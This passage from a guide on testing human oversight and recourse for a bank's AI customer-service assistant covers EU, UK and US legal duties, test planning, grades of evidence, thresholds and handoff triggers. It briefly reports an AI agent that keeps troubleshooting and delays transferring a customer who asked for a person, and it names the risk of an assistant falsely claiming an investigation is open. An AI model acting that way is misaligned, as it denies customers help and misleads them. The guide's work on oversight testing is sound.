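Article 14 sets no numerical limit on how quickly a reviewer must be able to step in or how many bad outputs she may miss. European standards bodies are supposed to add such detail. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

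The draft European standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published its edition on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the full text for sale from €105.20. The free table of contents shows which topics the draft covers, but not what it requires.

Even the headings in the table of contents from DIN go further than Article 14 in places. One is "reaction timeframe", which presumably concerns how long a person has to act before harm occurs. Another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it often will be with AI agents. Others cover "overload and conflict" and the review of oversight assignments.

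The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The bank's arrangements do not fit neatly into any of these, because an employee approves every refund above €50 before it goes through, without an alert prompting the check. The full text may well cover approval steps elsewhere.

The draft standard has two entries on automation bias, one for awareness and one for testing. The testing entry goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. If the final standard keeps it, providers who want the presumption of conformity would probably have to produce some test result. The draft also has separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state, so a tester could reasonably check these as four functions instead of one "human control" feature.

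Following the draft is voluntary and brings no presumption of conformity. For now, it is most useful as a list of things to test. Its clause numbers and contents may still change.

### Human review of automated decisions

Data protection law already applies to the bank, whether or not its assistant is high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. Here, the controller is the bank.

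A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are close to the requirements for recourse and predate generative AI applications.

Many of the assistant's decisions are probably too small to count. Refusing a €20 refund is unlikely to affect someone as significantly as a legal decision would. Blocking a customer's only card while she is abroad might, and so might adding a fraud marker that leads other banks to turn her away. A tester should therefore ask, for each action the application can take, whether it could seriously affect somebody.

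Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision with only token human involvement still counts as "solely" automated. For the involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the bank a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court reasoned that this view would leave a gap in people's protection, since the agency would not count as deciding and the bank could not explain the score.

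SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, so applying the judgment to a proposal and an approval inside one bank would extend it, though the extension seems natural. If the overdraft assistant proposes a refusal and employees accept nearly all such proposals, a customer could argue that the assistant made the decision. A tester can measure how often reviewers depart from proposals, but a low figure could mean either that reviewers approve blindly or that the proposals are good. Testers get much better evidence from how reviewers handle proposals that the testers know to be wrong. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone testing against it should check the current text.

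The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on it.

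The UK law is also looser than the GDPR because it generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. But the controller must tell people about any such decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Since 19 June 2026, UK controllers have also had to make it easy to complain about the use of personal data, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A bank can meet the acknowledgement deadline with an automatic email, so a tester should follow the complaint to its outcome.

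California's privacy regulator has made similar rules, summarised in Simpson Thacher's *California Privacy, Cybersecurity, And AI Update* (2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as finance, housing and employment. Businesses must notify consumers beforehand. They must also let consumers opt out, unless they offer a compliant appeal to a human reviewer. This gives them a practical reason to build a working appeal, since they would otherwise need a second process for everyone who opts out. The privacy act exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so these rules may matter less to the bank than to a landlord or an employer.

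A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to understand it. Under the AI Act's *Article 86*, someone whom a decision seriously affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems and, unlike GDPR Article 22, is not limited to solely automated ones. The overdraft customer could use it even though an employee approved the refusal.

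It is less clear when she could use this right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment did not change that date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. A cautious deployer would be ready to give explanations now. A tester can request an explanation of a sample decision and check whether a customer could tell from it what to dispute.

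### Reaching a person

California has the most specific rule on access to a human agent. Assembly Bill 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, gives customers a way to reach one from 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States and protects customers whose account address is in California (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026).

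During regular business hours, such a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person in every customer service channel, using ordinary words, prompts or menu choices. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Once the customer is connected, the business must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. It also may not present a chatbot as human.

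The statute requires only "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance with these duties, so a missed deadline is not automatically a violation. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and the statute excuses failures caused by emergencies or by circumstances beyond the business's control. A business with no telephone service on 1 January 2027 does not have to create one if customers can promptly reach an agent in another way.

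The exemptions cover hospitals' communications about health care, consumer reporting agencies, lines used only between businesses, and services that comply with certain state rules for telecoms and water companies. There is no exemption for banks, but the statute defines services as those that customers pay for and excludes free ones with an optional paid upgrade. A bank with free accounts might therefore argue that the statute doesn't cover some of its customers.

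Only public prosecutors can enforce the statute directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* adds that consumers may still try to sue under the state's general unfair competition law.

The main gap for recourse is that the agent must be a natural person who provides customer service or support, but need not have the power to correct anything. Air Canada would have had little trouble complying with a rule like this, since Moffatt reached an employee but got no refund. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce, in opposing the bill, argued that a fixed time limit would push agents to end calls faster so that they could reach the next person in the queue. Both problems are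 reasons for a tester to record how the conversation ended as well as how long it took to start.

A narrower California law already requires more of food delivery platforms. Since 1 January 2026, they have had to provide a human representative when automation cannot resolve a problem, and to give full refunds to the original payment method, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.

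New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require businesses to offer a single button or command for reaching a person and to keep records of every automated interaction for three years, PYMNTS reports. The proposal is not binding. If adopted, its record-keeping requirement would help customers seek recourse, since someone who complains after a year could still point to what the chatbot told her.

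EU consumer law takes a more general approach. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on a case that German consumer groups had brought against Amazon, whose website offered chat and a callback but made its telephone number hard to find. The Court held that the Consumer Rights Directive did not require every online seller to provide a telephone line, but did require some means for consumers to contact the seller quickly and communicate efficiently. Since 28 May 2022, a stricter rule has required sellers to give a telephone number and an email address before the consumer commits to a purchase. The judgment predates today's chatbots and does not settle whether one could count as efficient contact, though a chatbot that repeats the same wrong answer would be unlikely to qualify.

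Those provisions do not cover financial services. Since 19 June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has covered financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as opening an account in an app. If the trader uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer has a right to human intervention before signing and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Member states apply the directive through national law, and more specific EU rules for a particular service can take priority. This right is perhaps the closest match in this section for the bank's assistant, although the directive does not define which cases are justified. A customer whose card the assistant has wrongly blocked would seem to have a good claim.

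The second Payment Services Directive gives a bank 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment service, or 35 in exceptional situations if it explains the delay. When a customer reports a payment they did not authorise, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. Telling the assistant plausibly counts as telling the bank, so if the assistant fails to pass the report to staff, the bank could be in breach within a day or so.

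These rules help the bank's customers much more than they help the shop that loses a payment. The shop is not the bank's customer and, if it is a company, data protection law gives it no right to human review. Its recourse depends mostly on its contract with its own payment provider. A deployer that designs its complaints process only to meet its legal duties may therefore leave some of those affected with no way to complain.

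### From duties to test questions

The table is current as of December 2026. Its questions often go beyond the legal minimum, because a document can show compliance with several of these duties even when the arrangement it describes does not work. The test plan should set how much a tester relies on documents and how much on experiments.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies from | Question for the tester |
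|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 | Does a new customer learn this by the time she sends her first message? |
| Enable overseers to understand and monitor the system (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Can reviewers name its known weaknesses and notice a staged malfunction? |
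| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Do reviewers reject convincing outputs that testers know to be wrong? |
| Enable overseers to interpret outputs (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Do different reviewers explain the same output correctly? |
| Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse outputs (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Can an ordinary reviewer do each of these, and does the account show the result? |
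| Enable overseers to stop the system in a safe state (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | After a stop in mid-task, do all actions cease, and what happens to unfinished cases? |
| Assign competent, trained and supported people with authority (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Can the person on duty refuse a proposal alone, and does she have time to check it? |
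| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Who can suspend it, and what did that person do after the last serious warning? |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Can staff retrieve the full log of a named case from six months ago? |
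| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers of most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, though perhaps with no effect until December 2027 | Could a customer tell from the explanation what to dispute? |
| Provide human intervention and a way to contest decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Controllers that make solely automated decisions with significant effects | 25 May 2018 | Does a person with authority re-examine the case and sometimes change the result? |
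| Provide safeguards where there is no meaningful human involvement (UK) | Controllers that make significant decisions | 5 February 2026 | What does the reviewer look at before she decides, and does she ever depart from the proposal? |
| Acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days (UK) | Controllers | 19 June 2026 | Does a test complaint get an acknowledgement on time, and an outcome after it? |
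| Offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer (California privacy rules) | Businesses that automate significant decisions | 1 January 2027 | Can a consumer find the appeal, and can the reviewer change the decision? |
| Connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or by appointment (California, AB 1609) | Businesses with over $500 million in US revenue | 1 January 2027 | When testers ask in ordinary words at busy times, how long do they wait, and can the agent fix the problem? |
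| Offer one button or command for a person and keep records for three years (New York City) | Businesses | Proposal only | Does one step reach a person, and does the record survive? |
| Provide human intervention where online tools serve customers (Directive 2023/2673) | Traders in financial services sold at a distance | 19 June 2026 | Can a customer get a person before signing, and after a serious mistake? |
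| Answer payment complaints within 15 business days (second Payment Services Directive) | Payment service providers | 13 January 2018 | Does a complaint made through the assistant reach the complaints desk, and on which day does the answer arrive? |

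## Planning a test: what to examine and what counts as a pass

Legal duties are a poor starting point for a test plan. Some harms fall under no duty the bank has, such as the shop's lost payment, and some duties concern harms that a particular application cannot cause. A tester can avoid both problems by starting from the harms and planning in five steps:

1. List the harmful outcomes that the application could cause.
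2. Draw every path by which somebody could notice each outcome and correct it.
3. Name the person who acts on each path and what she has the authority to do.
4. Choose tests for each path.
5. Fix the threshold for each test, meaning the result that counts as a pass, before running it.

### Harmful outcomes and paths to correction

IMDA describes two ways to choose which risks to test. A deployer can rate every risk in a comprehensive framework, or it can start from what matters to itself and to the people affected. IMDA considers the first more reassuring when the stakes are high, and the second faster but harder to justify afterwards. Starting from the people affected is probably safer for recourse, since many frameworks barely mention it.

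Each entry on the list should describe what happens to a person, such as "a customer pays a fee she does not owe", rather than a fault in the model, such as "the assistant hallucinates". Several different faults could cause the same harm. The bank's list might include a fraud report that nobody acts on, a wrongly refused refund, a wrongly blocked card, and a groundless dispute that costs a shop its payment.

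A path starts where somebody could notice the problem and ends where the harm stops or somebody repairs it. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a €30 refund. Reviewers see only proposals above €50, so they wouldn't notice. An analyst who reads a sample of chats might notice, or the customer might notice and complain. If nobody reads chats, the customer's complaint is the only path. The steps on these paths correspond to the shares in the earlier formula for uncorrected errors, so the drawing also shows which shares the tests need to estimate.

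Some outcomes have no path to recourse. For example, the shop may have no way to complain to the customer's bank. The tester should report this immediately, because the bank needs to build a path before anyone can test it.

### Who acts, and with what authority

For the third step, testers can use Gaube and colleagues' division of an AI deployment into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, the people who use it or work with it, and the rules they follow. At the bank, the work is helping customers with their accounts. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and intervene in it, along with their tools, rules and working conditions.

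Testers usually need to divide the oversight layer further into the real-time, systemic and compliance oversight described earlier. People in all three follow the same loop: they monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene if necessary, and then monitor the effect. They also pass on problems they cannot fix themselves.

Gaube and colleagues turned this structure into a documentation template. The table applies its oversight entries to the bank, with invented details.

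| Entry | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop wrong refunds above €50 and take over cases from the assistant | Find faults that recur across cases | Make sure the bank meets its legal and contractual duties |
| Technology | Approval screen and handoff queue | Dashboard of refunds, disputes, handoffs and complaints | Log search and a list of deadlines |
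| Personnel and authority | Reviewers, who can refuse a refund; service centre employees, who can correct an account | The assistant's manager, who can change its instructions or switch off an action | A compliance officer, who can suspend the assistant |
| Organisation | Shifts, time allowed per case, night cover | Weekly meeting with reviewers and the complaints desk | Direct line to the bank's risk committee |
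| Monitor | Every proposal and handoff | Weekly totals and a sample of chats | Serious complaints and incidents as they arrive |
| Assess risk | Does the proposal fit the customer's messages and payments? | How many people does the fault affect, and how badly? | Could the bank be in breach? |
| Decide | Written refund rules, then judgement | Investigate after three reports of the same fault in a day | Suspend if customers may lose money and no quick fix exists |
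| Intervene | Override the proposal or take over the chat | Correct the instructions or pause refunds | Suspend the assistant and order corrections |

Filling in the template can expose problems before testing starts. Gaube and colleagues tried it on an AI system that scores job interviews and found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The bank has a similar problem if its manager and its compliance officer can both halt refunds but neither is on duty on Sunday night.

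The template's other trials covered air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues report that it helped them identify risks they might have overlooked, but they were judging their own tool and did not compare the results with plans made without it. A completed template can also be too vague to test. In the hiring example, overseers use their training, duties and discretion to decide when to intervene, so a tester has no definite action to look for. For this reason, the bank's table specifies three reports in a day.

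The template has no separate entry for recourse, so the tester has to add one. The entry should state how an affected person can complain, which employee decides the complaint, which records that employee can open, and what the employee can correct.

Gaube and colleagues also list preconditions for monitoring and intervention, which a tester can turn into five questions about each path. Does the person have the right information? Can she notice the signs of trouble in it? Does she interpret them correctly? Can she act? Would any action work in the time available? The repair depends on which precondition fails. If the approval screen leaves out the customer's messages, the bank has to change the screen, whereas training might help if reviewers see the messages but misread them.

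### Checklists and experiments

The fourth step is choosing tests, which means weighing cost against strength of evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

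Checklists take little effort, but oversight that does not work can still pass them. The bank could truthfully tick all three items even if its reviewers approved every refund they were shown. Checklists also have no natural end, since an auditor could always add another item on reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts.

At the other extreme is an experiment in which real overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies. A single study may not be conclusive, and its results may not hold in other settings. The deployer also has to decide whether to repeat the experiment after each software update or change of staff. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*,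 a later version of the paper, mentions this difficulty in its abstract.

Testing in only one setting is a smaller problem for a bank than for a regulator, because the bank needs to know about its own reviewers, not whether the result also holds in a hospital. Even so, a good result from the bank's refund reviewers would reveal little about the employees who handle fraud.

Existing guidance leans towards checklists. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, match the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them and label each one a control (a process-based safeguard) or a test (an empirical evaluation). All seven entries under human agency and oversight are controls, including manual override. The transfer of control to a human after a failure is also labelled a control, although most of the entries around it on technical robustness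 are tests. An auditor who follows these labels could therefore complete the oversight section without observing anyone overseeing the system. The labels don't prevent a tester from checking an override by using it, and Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive.

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) has a similar weakness on recourse. One of its controls is a feedback mechanism that lets customers and others rate the accuracy and relevance of outputs. The bank then analyses this feedback to find faults, but it could do so without refunding any customers. Another control comes closer to providing recourse, because it covers escalating problematic outputs and, where applicable, contacting users to correct those outputs.

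Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. Running experiments only then would save money, but it would miss the most dangerous case, where oversight clearly passes the checklist but does not work. They describe finding a middle ground between checklists and experiments as a challenge for the near future, but do not propose one.

### Four grades of evidence

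As a middle ground, testers could grade the evidence for each control. The table uses the reviewer's power to refuse a refund as its example.

| Grade | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented | A written procedure states that reviewers can refuse refunds | The approval screen may have no way to refuse |
| 2. Present | The tester finds the "reject" option on an ordinary reviewer's screen | The money may go out anyway |
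| 3. Works when staged | A reviewer rejects a refund on a test account, and no money moves | Reviewers may not use the option when they are busy |
| 4. Works in normal use | During ordinary shifts, reviewers reject wrong refunds that testers have planted without telling them which ones | The result may not hold for other teams, busier days or different errors |

The tester works up through the grades and stops at the first failure. If the "reject" option does not stop the payment, there is no point in testing whether reviewers use it. The exception is grade 1, because a control can work without being documented. For example, one experienced employee may know how to handle fraud reports even though nobody has written the procedure down. The bank should document it before she leaves, but the tester can continue.

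The required grade should depend on the harm. The Association of Banks in Singapore applies the same reasoning to oversight, suggesting that periodic checks may be enough for an application that directs users to forms, while one that approves reimbursements may need comprehensive human monitoring. By analogy, grade 2 might be enough for a button that reports a spelling mistake, and grade 3 for a rarely used export of chat logs. Controls that protect people from large or irreversible losses should reach grade 4. When a safe grade 4 test is impossible, the verdict should give the grade the control did reach, so that nobody mistakes success in a staged test for proof that the control works under real working conditions.

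### What technical tests can and cannot reach

IMDA distinguishes between output and component testing for software, and the distinction also works fairly well for oversight. An output test follows a whole case. For example, the tester disputes a wrong fee as a customer would and checks whether it is refunded. A component test examines one step, such as whether the words "I didn't make this payment" trigger a handoff.

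Testing both the output and the steps inside the application is useful because, as IMDA points out, a correct output can hide an internal fault. A fraud report might reach an employee only because the customer lost patience and typed "human", while the fraud trigger never fired. The output test would pass, but a customer who didn't ask for a human would get no help.

IMDA also describes removing a component and comparing the application's performance with and without it. On a test system, the tester can run the same refund proposals with and without human review and count how many wrong refunds go through each time. The difference is the number of wrong refunds the reviewers stopped, which is zero if they approve everything.

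Technical tests can establish whether triggers fire, cases reach the right queue with the customer's messages attached, controls work and logs are complete. They reveal much less about reviewers' authority, workload and incentives. For example, the screen may let a reviewer refuse a €5,000 refund even though her manager has told her to ask first. Testers can use rosters and case counts to work out how many minutes she has for each proposal, and the bonus rules to see whether she earns more by working quickly than by working carefully.

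Interviews can fill some of these gaps, though staff may give the answer they think their employer wants. The tester should speak to several reviewers separately, without their manager, and ask about particular events. "Tell me about the last refund you refused" will probably get a more useful answer than "Can you refuse refunds?", and the tester can check that answer against the log. Combining methods like this is established practice in security. NIST, the US standards agency, sets out three methods for assessing security controls (examine, interview and test) and defines levels of depth and coverage for each.

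### Setting thresholds before the test

IMDA advises deployers to set thresholds before testing, so that they have to decide what they can accept and cannot choose a threshold to fit the results. Without a threshold set in advance, a bank that found its reviewers had caught 60% of planted errors could decide that 60% was a pass. Deployers may tighten or relax a threshold later, but only with evidence and a written explanation.

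A hard gate is a threshold that the application must meet regardless of its other results. IMDA recommends hard gates for severe or irreversible harms, where even rare failures are unacceptable. It gives the example of Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

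In oversight tests, hard gates, which allow no failures, suit automated steps better than human reviewers. The bank can reasonably require that a rejected refund never goes out and that a fraud report always creates a case. Reviewers will miss a planted error if they see enough cases, so requiring a perfect record from them is unreasonable. If even one miss would do too much harm, the bank needs another safeguard, such as a delay before large payments or a lower limit on what the assistant can do.

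Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests setting thresholds by comparison with human performance, similar applications, the underlying model, an earlier version or the results of a quick sample test. The underlying model is not a useful comparison here because it has no process for handling complaints, and other banks may not share their figures. The most useful comparison is often with the service the assistant replaced. If telephone staff used to send 97% of fraud reports to the right team, the assistant should do at least as well.

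But the old service may have been bad. If customers waited 50 minutes on the telephone, a 45-minute wait in the chat would pass a comparative threshold but still leave a thief plenty of time. So the plan also needs an absolute minimum standard, which the law sometimes sets.

Some thresholds also have to be set in pairs. For example, a limit on missed handoffs needs a limit on unnecessary ones, because an assistant that passed every chat to an employee would miss no handoffs but would soon overwhelm the fraud team with questions about opening hours.

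### A complete plan row: a customer reports a fraudulent payment

The table below shows one row of the bank's test plan, set out vertically. In this test, a customer tells the assistant that she did not make a €400 payment. All the numbers are invented, and a real bank would set its own based on its fraud losses, staffing and legal deadlines.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Nobody acts on the report in time, so the customer loses more money or waits too long for a refund |
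| Others affected | A joint account holder whose card stops working; the shop, if the customer made the payment and forgot it |
| Path A: handoff | The assistant blocks the card and passes the chat to the fraud team |
| Path B: customer's request | The customer asks for a person, in the chat or by telephone |
| Path C: daily check | An analyst looks through the previous day's chats for fraud reports that created no case |
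| Path D: complaint | The customer complains, and the complaints desk reopens the case |
| Who acts, and with what authority | Fraud employee: block or unblock cards, try to recover the payment, refund it. Analyst: open a fraud case. Complaints employee: order a refund and correct the bank's records |
| Output tests | Send staged fraud reports in varied wording, by day and by night, from test accounts; file test complaints, which have a known right outcome, and follow them to the end |
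| Component tests | Check the trigger, the queue, the card block, the details passed on and the log separately |
| Interviews and records | Ask fraud employees what they can do without approval; check night rosters, cases per hour and bonus rules |
| Required grade | Grade 4 for paths A and B; grade 3 for paths C and D |
| Hard gates | Every staged report creates a fraud case; the assistant never tells a customer that the bank is investigating when no case exists |
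| Other thresholds | A fraud employee opens 95% of cases within 10 minutes, and the median wait is no longer than by telephone; at least 95% of handoffs include the payment, the amount and the customer's own words; at most 5% of staged chats about other matters reach the fraud team |
| Repeat the test | After any change to the model, its instructions, the queue or the fraud team's shifts |

The hard gates apply to path A because the other paths are slower or depend on the customer. The daily check may not find a missed report until the next morning, after a thief has used the card again. If the assistant falsely assured a customer that the bank was already investigating, the customer would have little reason to phone or complain, which would weaken paths B and D as well.

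Path C could also fail together with path A. If the analyst searches the chats with the same software that triggers handoffs, she will miss the same reports that path A misses. The tester should check how she searches, and the bank could also have her read a random sample of chats.

Suppose the tester sends 40 staged reports and 39 create a fraud case. In the other, the customer writes "my ex still has my card details and there's €400 gone", and the assistant explains how to change a PIN. The bank has failed the hard gate despite a 97.5% success rate. It should correct the trigger and rerun the whole set, adding several new descriptions of the same situation, because a fix for one sentence might not work when another customer words it differently. Even 40 successes out of 40 would leave some chance of a missed report, so the bank should keep the daily check.

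## Testing whether the application hands cases to a person

When the assistant answered a report of a missing €400 with instructions for changing a PIN, it failed to detect that the customer needed a person. Even when an assistant does detect this, it may send the case to a queue that nobody watches, or promise a call from an employee who was never told about the customer. Testers therefore have to check both the decision to hand over and the transfer that follows.

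### What should trigger a handoff

Six kinds of event commonly call for a handoff. The table shows how each might arise at the bank, how developers usually detect it, and where a tester might look for gaps.

| Trigger | Example | Usual mechanism | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "Can I talk to someone real?" | Rule, classifier or transfer tool | Requests without the words "human" or "agent" |
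| Repeated failure | A customer explains the same wrong fee for the third time | Counter | Changing the subject and coming back |
| High stakes | A disputed house deposit | Rule on amount or type of case | A large loss described without a figure |
| Danger to the user | A customer is afraid of the partner who controls her account | Classifier | Hints instead of plain statements |
| Low confidence | The assistant cannot tell which of two payments she means | Score threshold | Wrong answers that the model gives confidently |
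| Lack of authority | She wants a penalty waived that only a manager can waive | Limits on tools, plus a rule | Requests just above the limit |

Rules are the easiest mechanism to test because the same input always gives the same result, but they fail on cases their authors did not foresee. A rule that matches the word "agent" won't transfer a customer who types "is anyone actually there?" and may transfer one who asks about a payment to her travel agent.

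*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a more robust rule for customer service. The software records clarifying questions and requests for a person during the conversation, and uses this record to decide whether to escalate. It resets the record when the topic changes, so if a customer fails twice to get a fee explained, asks about something else and then returns to the fee, the first two attempts may no longer count.

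*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate language model checks for signs that a customer wants to end the chat or is vulnerable, and directs those customers elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line.

Developers can also give the main model a transfer tool, a function it calls when it decides that a person should take over. This handles unusual wording better, but the model may delay the transfer. In a telecoms conversation reproduced in *XYEval* (2026), a customer says that a human agent would solve the problem. The AI agent works through more settings and transfers the customer only after they ask again more bluntly. More troubleshooting may be reasonable when a customer only wonders whether a person could help, but it is hard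 to defend after a plain request.

A score threshold triggers a handoff when the model's confidence score falls below a set value. Other signals can also trigger one. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes comparing generated medication instructions with the patient's structured medication data and sending contradictions to mandatory human review. The paper reports no user study. A bank could similarly compare the amounts in an answer with those in the account.

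Limits on tools can stop an unauthorised refund, but they don't connect the customer with someone who can authorise it. An assistant that correctly refuses an €80 refund and then ends the chat has still failed to hand the case to a person.

The trigger for a handoff also affects how much the person can still do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a chat moved to a person because the problem was beyond the AI's capabilities, customer ratings and repeat attempts were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats that people handled throughout. When an algorithm escalated a chat because it detected frustration or scepticism, the chat ran longer and service quality was worse. Those cases may have been harder from the start, so the late handoff probably doesn't fully explain the worse results. Still, a frustration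 trigger looks more useful as a backup than as the main route to a person.

### Building the test set

Domain experts should label each test case as one that the assistant must, may or must not hand over. At the bank, these experts would be experienced fraud and service employees. The "may" label is for cases on which sensible employees disagree, such as when a customer grumbles about a fee but asks for nothing. The tester should not count these cases as missed or needless handoffs, but should report how many the assistant transferred, because transfers take up staff time.

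Even specialists often disagree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had licensed clinicians rate how chatbots responded to simulated users at risk of suicide. The clinicians disagreed 34% of the time on whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. At least two experts should therefore label each case independently. If they disagree, the bank may need to clarify its policy before trying to improve the assistant.

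Dropping disputed cases makes a test's results tidier, but it also makes the test easier. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 482 conversations about emergency referral from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It left out 29 of them because physicians had not settled on a single category. That is defensible when comparing models, but a bank's customers will keep sending ambiguous cases.

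Each label should also include a deadline for the handoff, set at a point in the conversation. CARE-Bench, the main benchmark that You and colleagues used, presents the same medical case at successive stages, and the right action can change as more facts become available. Similarly, when a customer writes "There's a payment I don't recognise", the application may need to ask a question. Once she adds that her card was stolen on Tuesday, it must transfer the case to the fraud team. Without a deadline in the label, a transfer after twelve messages would score as well as one after two.

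Testers need to run conversations of several turns, because many cases become clear only over that length. They can have a second model play the customer, with a goal and some facts that the assistant has not been given. NatWest's researchers built simulated customers of this kind, called "digital twins", from telephone transcripts and case records, and ran about 3,000 transcript-based cases.

Simulated customers can be unrealistically easy to help. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, using 100 invented users. Early versions of these users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Instructions alone may not fix this. In the validation study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user disclosed risk matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time,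 though most mismatches were by one level. A bank that has a model write 50 "indirect" requests should have someone read them and count how many are indirect.

The simulated customer can also invalidate the test. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, all eight annotated simulator errors in the telecoms conversations occurred because the simulated customer ended the chat before the agent could make the transfer. A tester who overlooked this would record those chats as missed handoffs. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, tells its simulated callers to stay on the line until the agent says that the transfer is happening. It also tells some callers to refuse a transfer, a case that other testers could usefully include. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) adds a separate audit of the simulated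 customer that flags faults such as ending a chat while a promised action is still pending.

People should write the most sensitive cases by hand, preferably basing them on past complaints. For example, "I can't do this any more" might refer to the chat or to the customer's life. A test set should include both meanings, with enough context for an expert to tell them apart.

Testers need separate cases for users who write in languages other than English. NatWest's assistant blocks messages that are not in English to protect against misuse, so a tester would want to know what happens when someone reports a theft in Polish. VERA-MH exists only in English, and Belli and colleagues warn against translating it automatically because indirect references to suicide vary by language. The same caution applies to how people express shame about a scam or fear of a relative, so fluent speakers should write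 the cases in each language.

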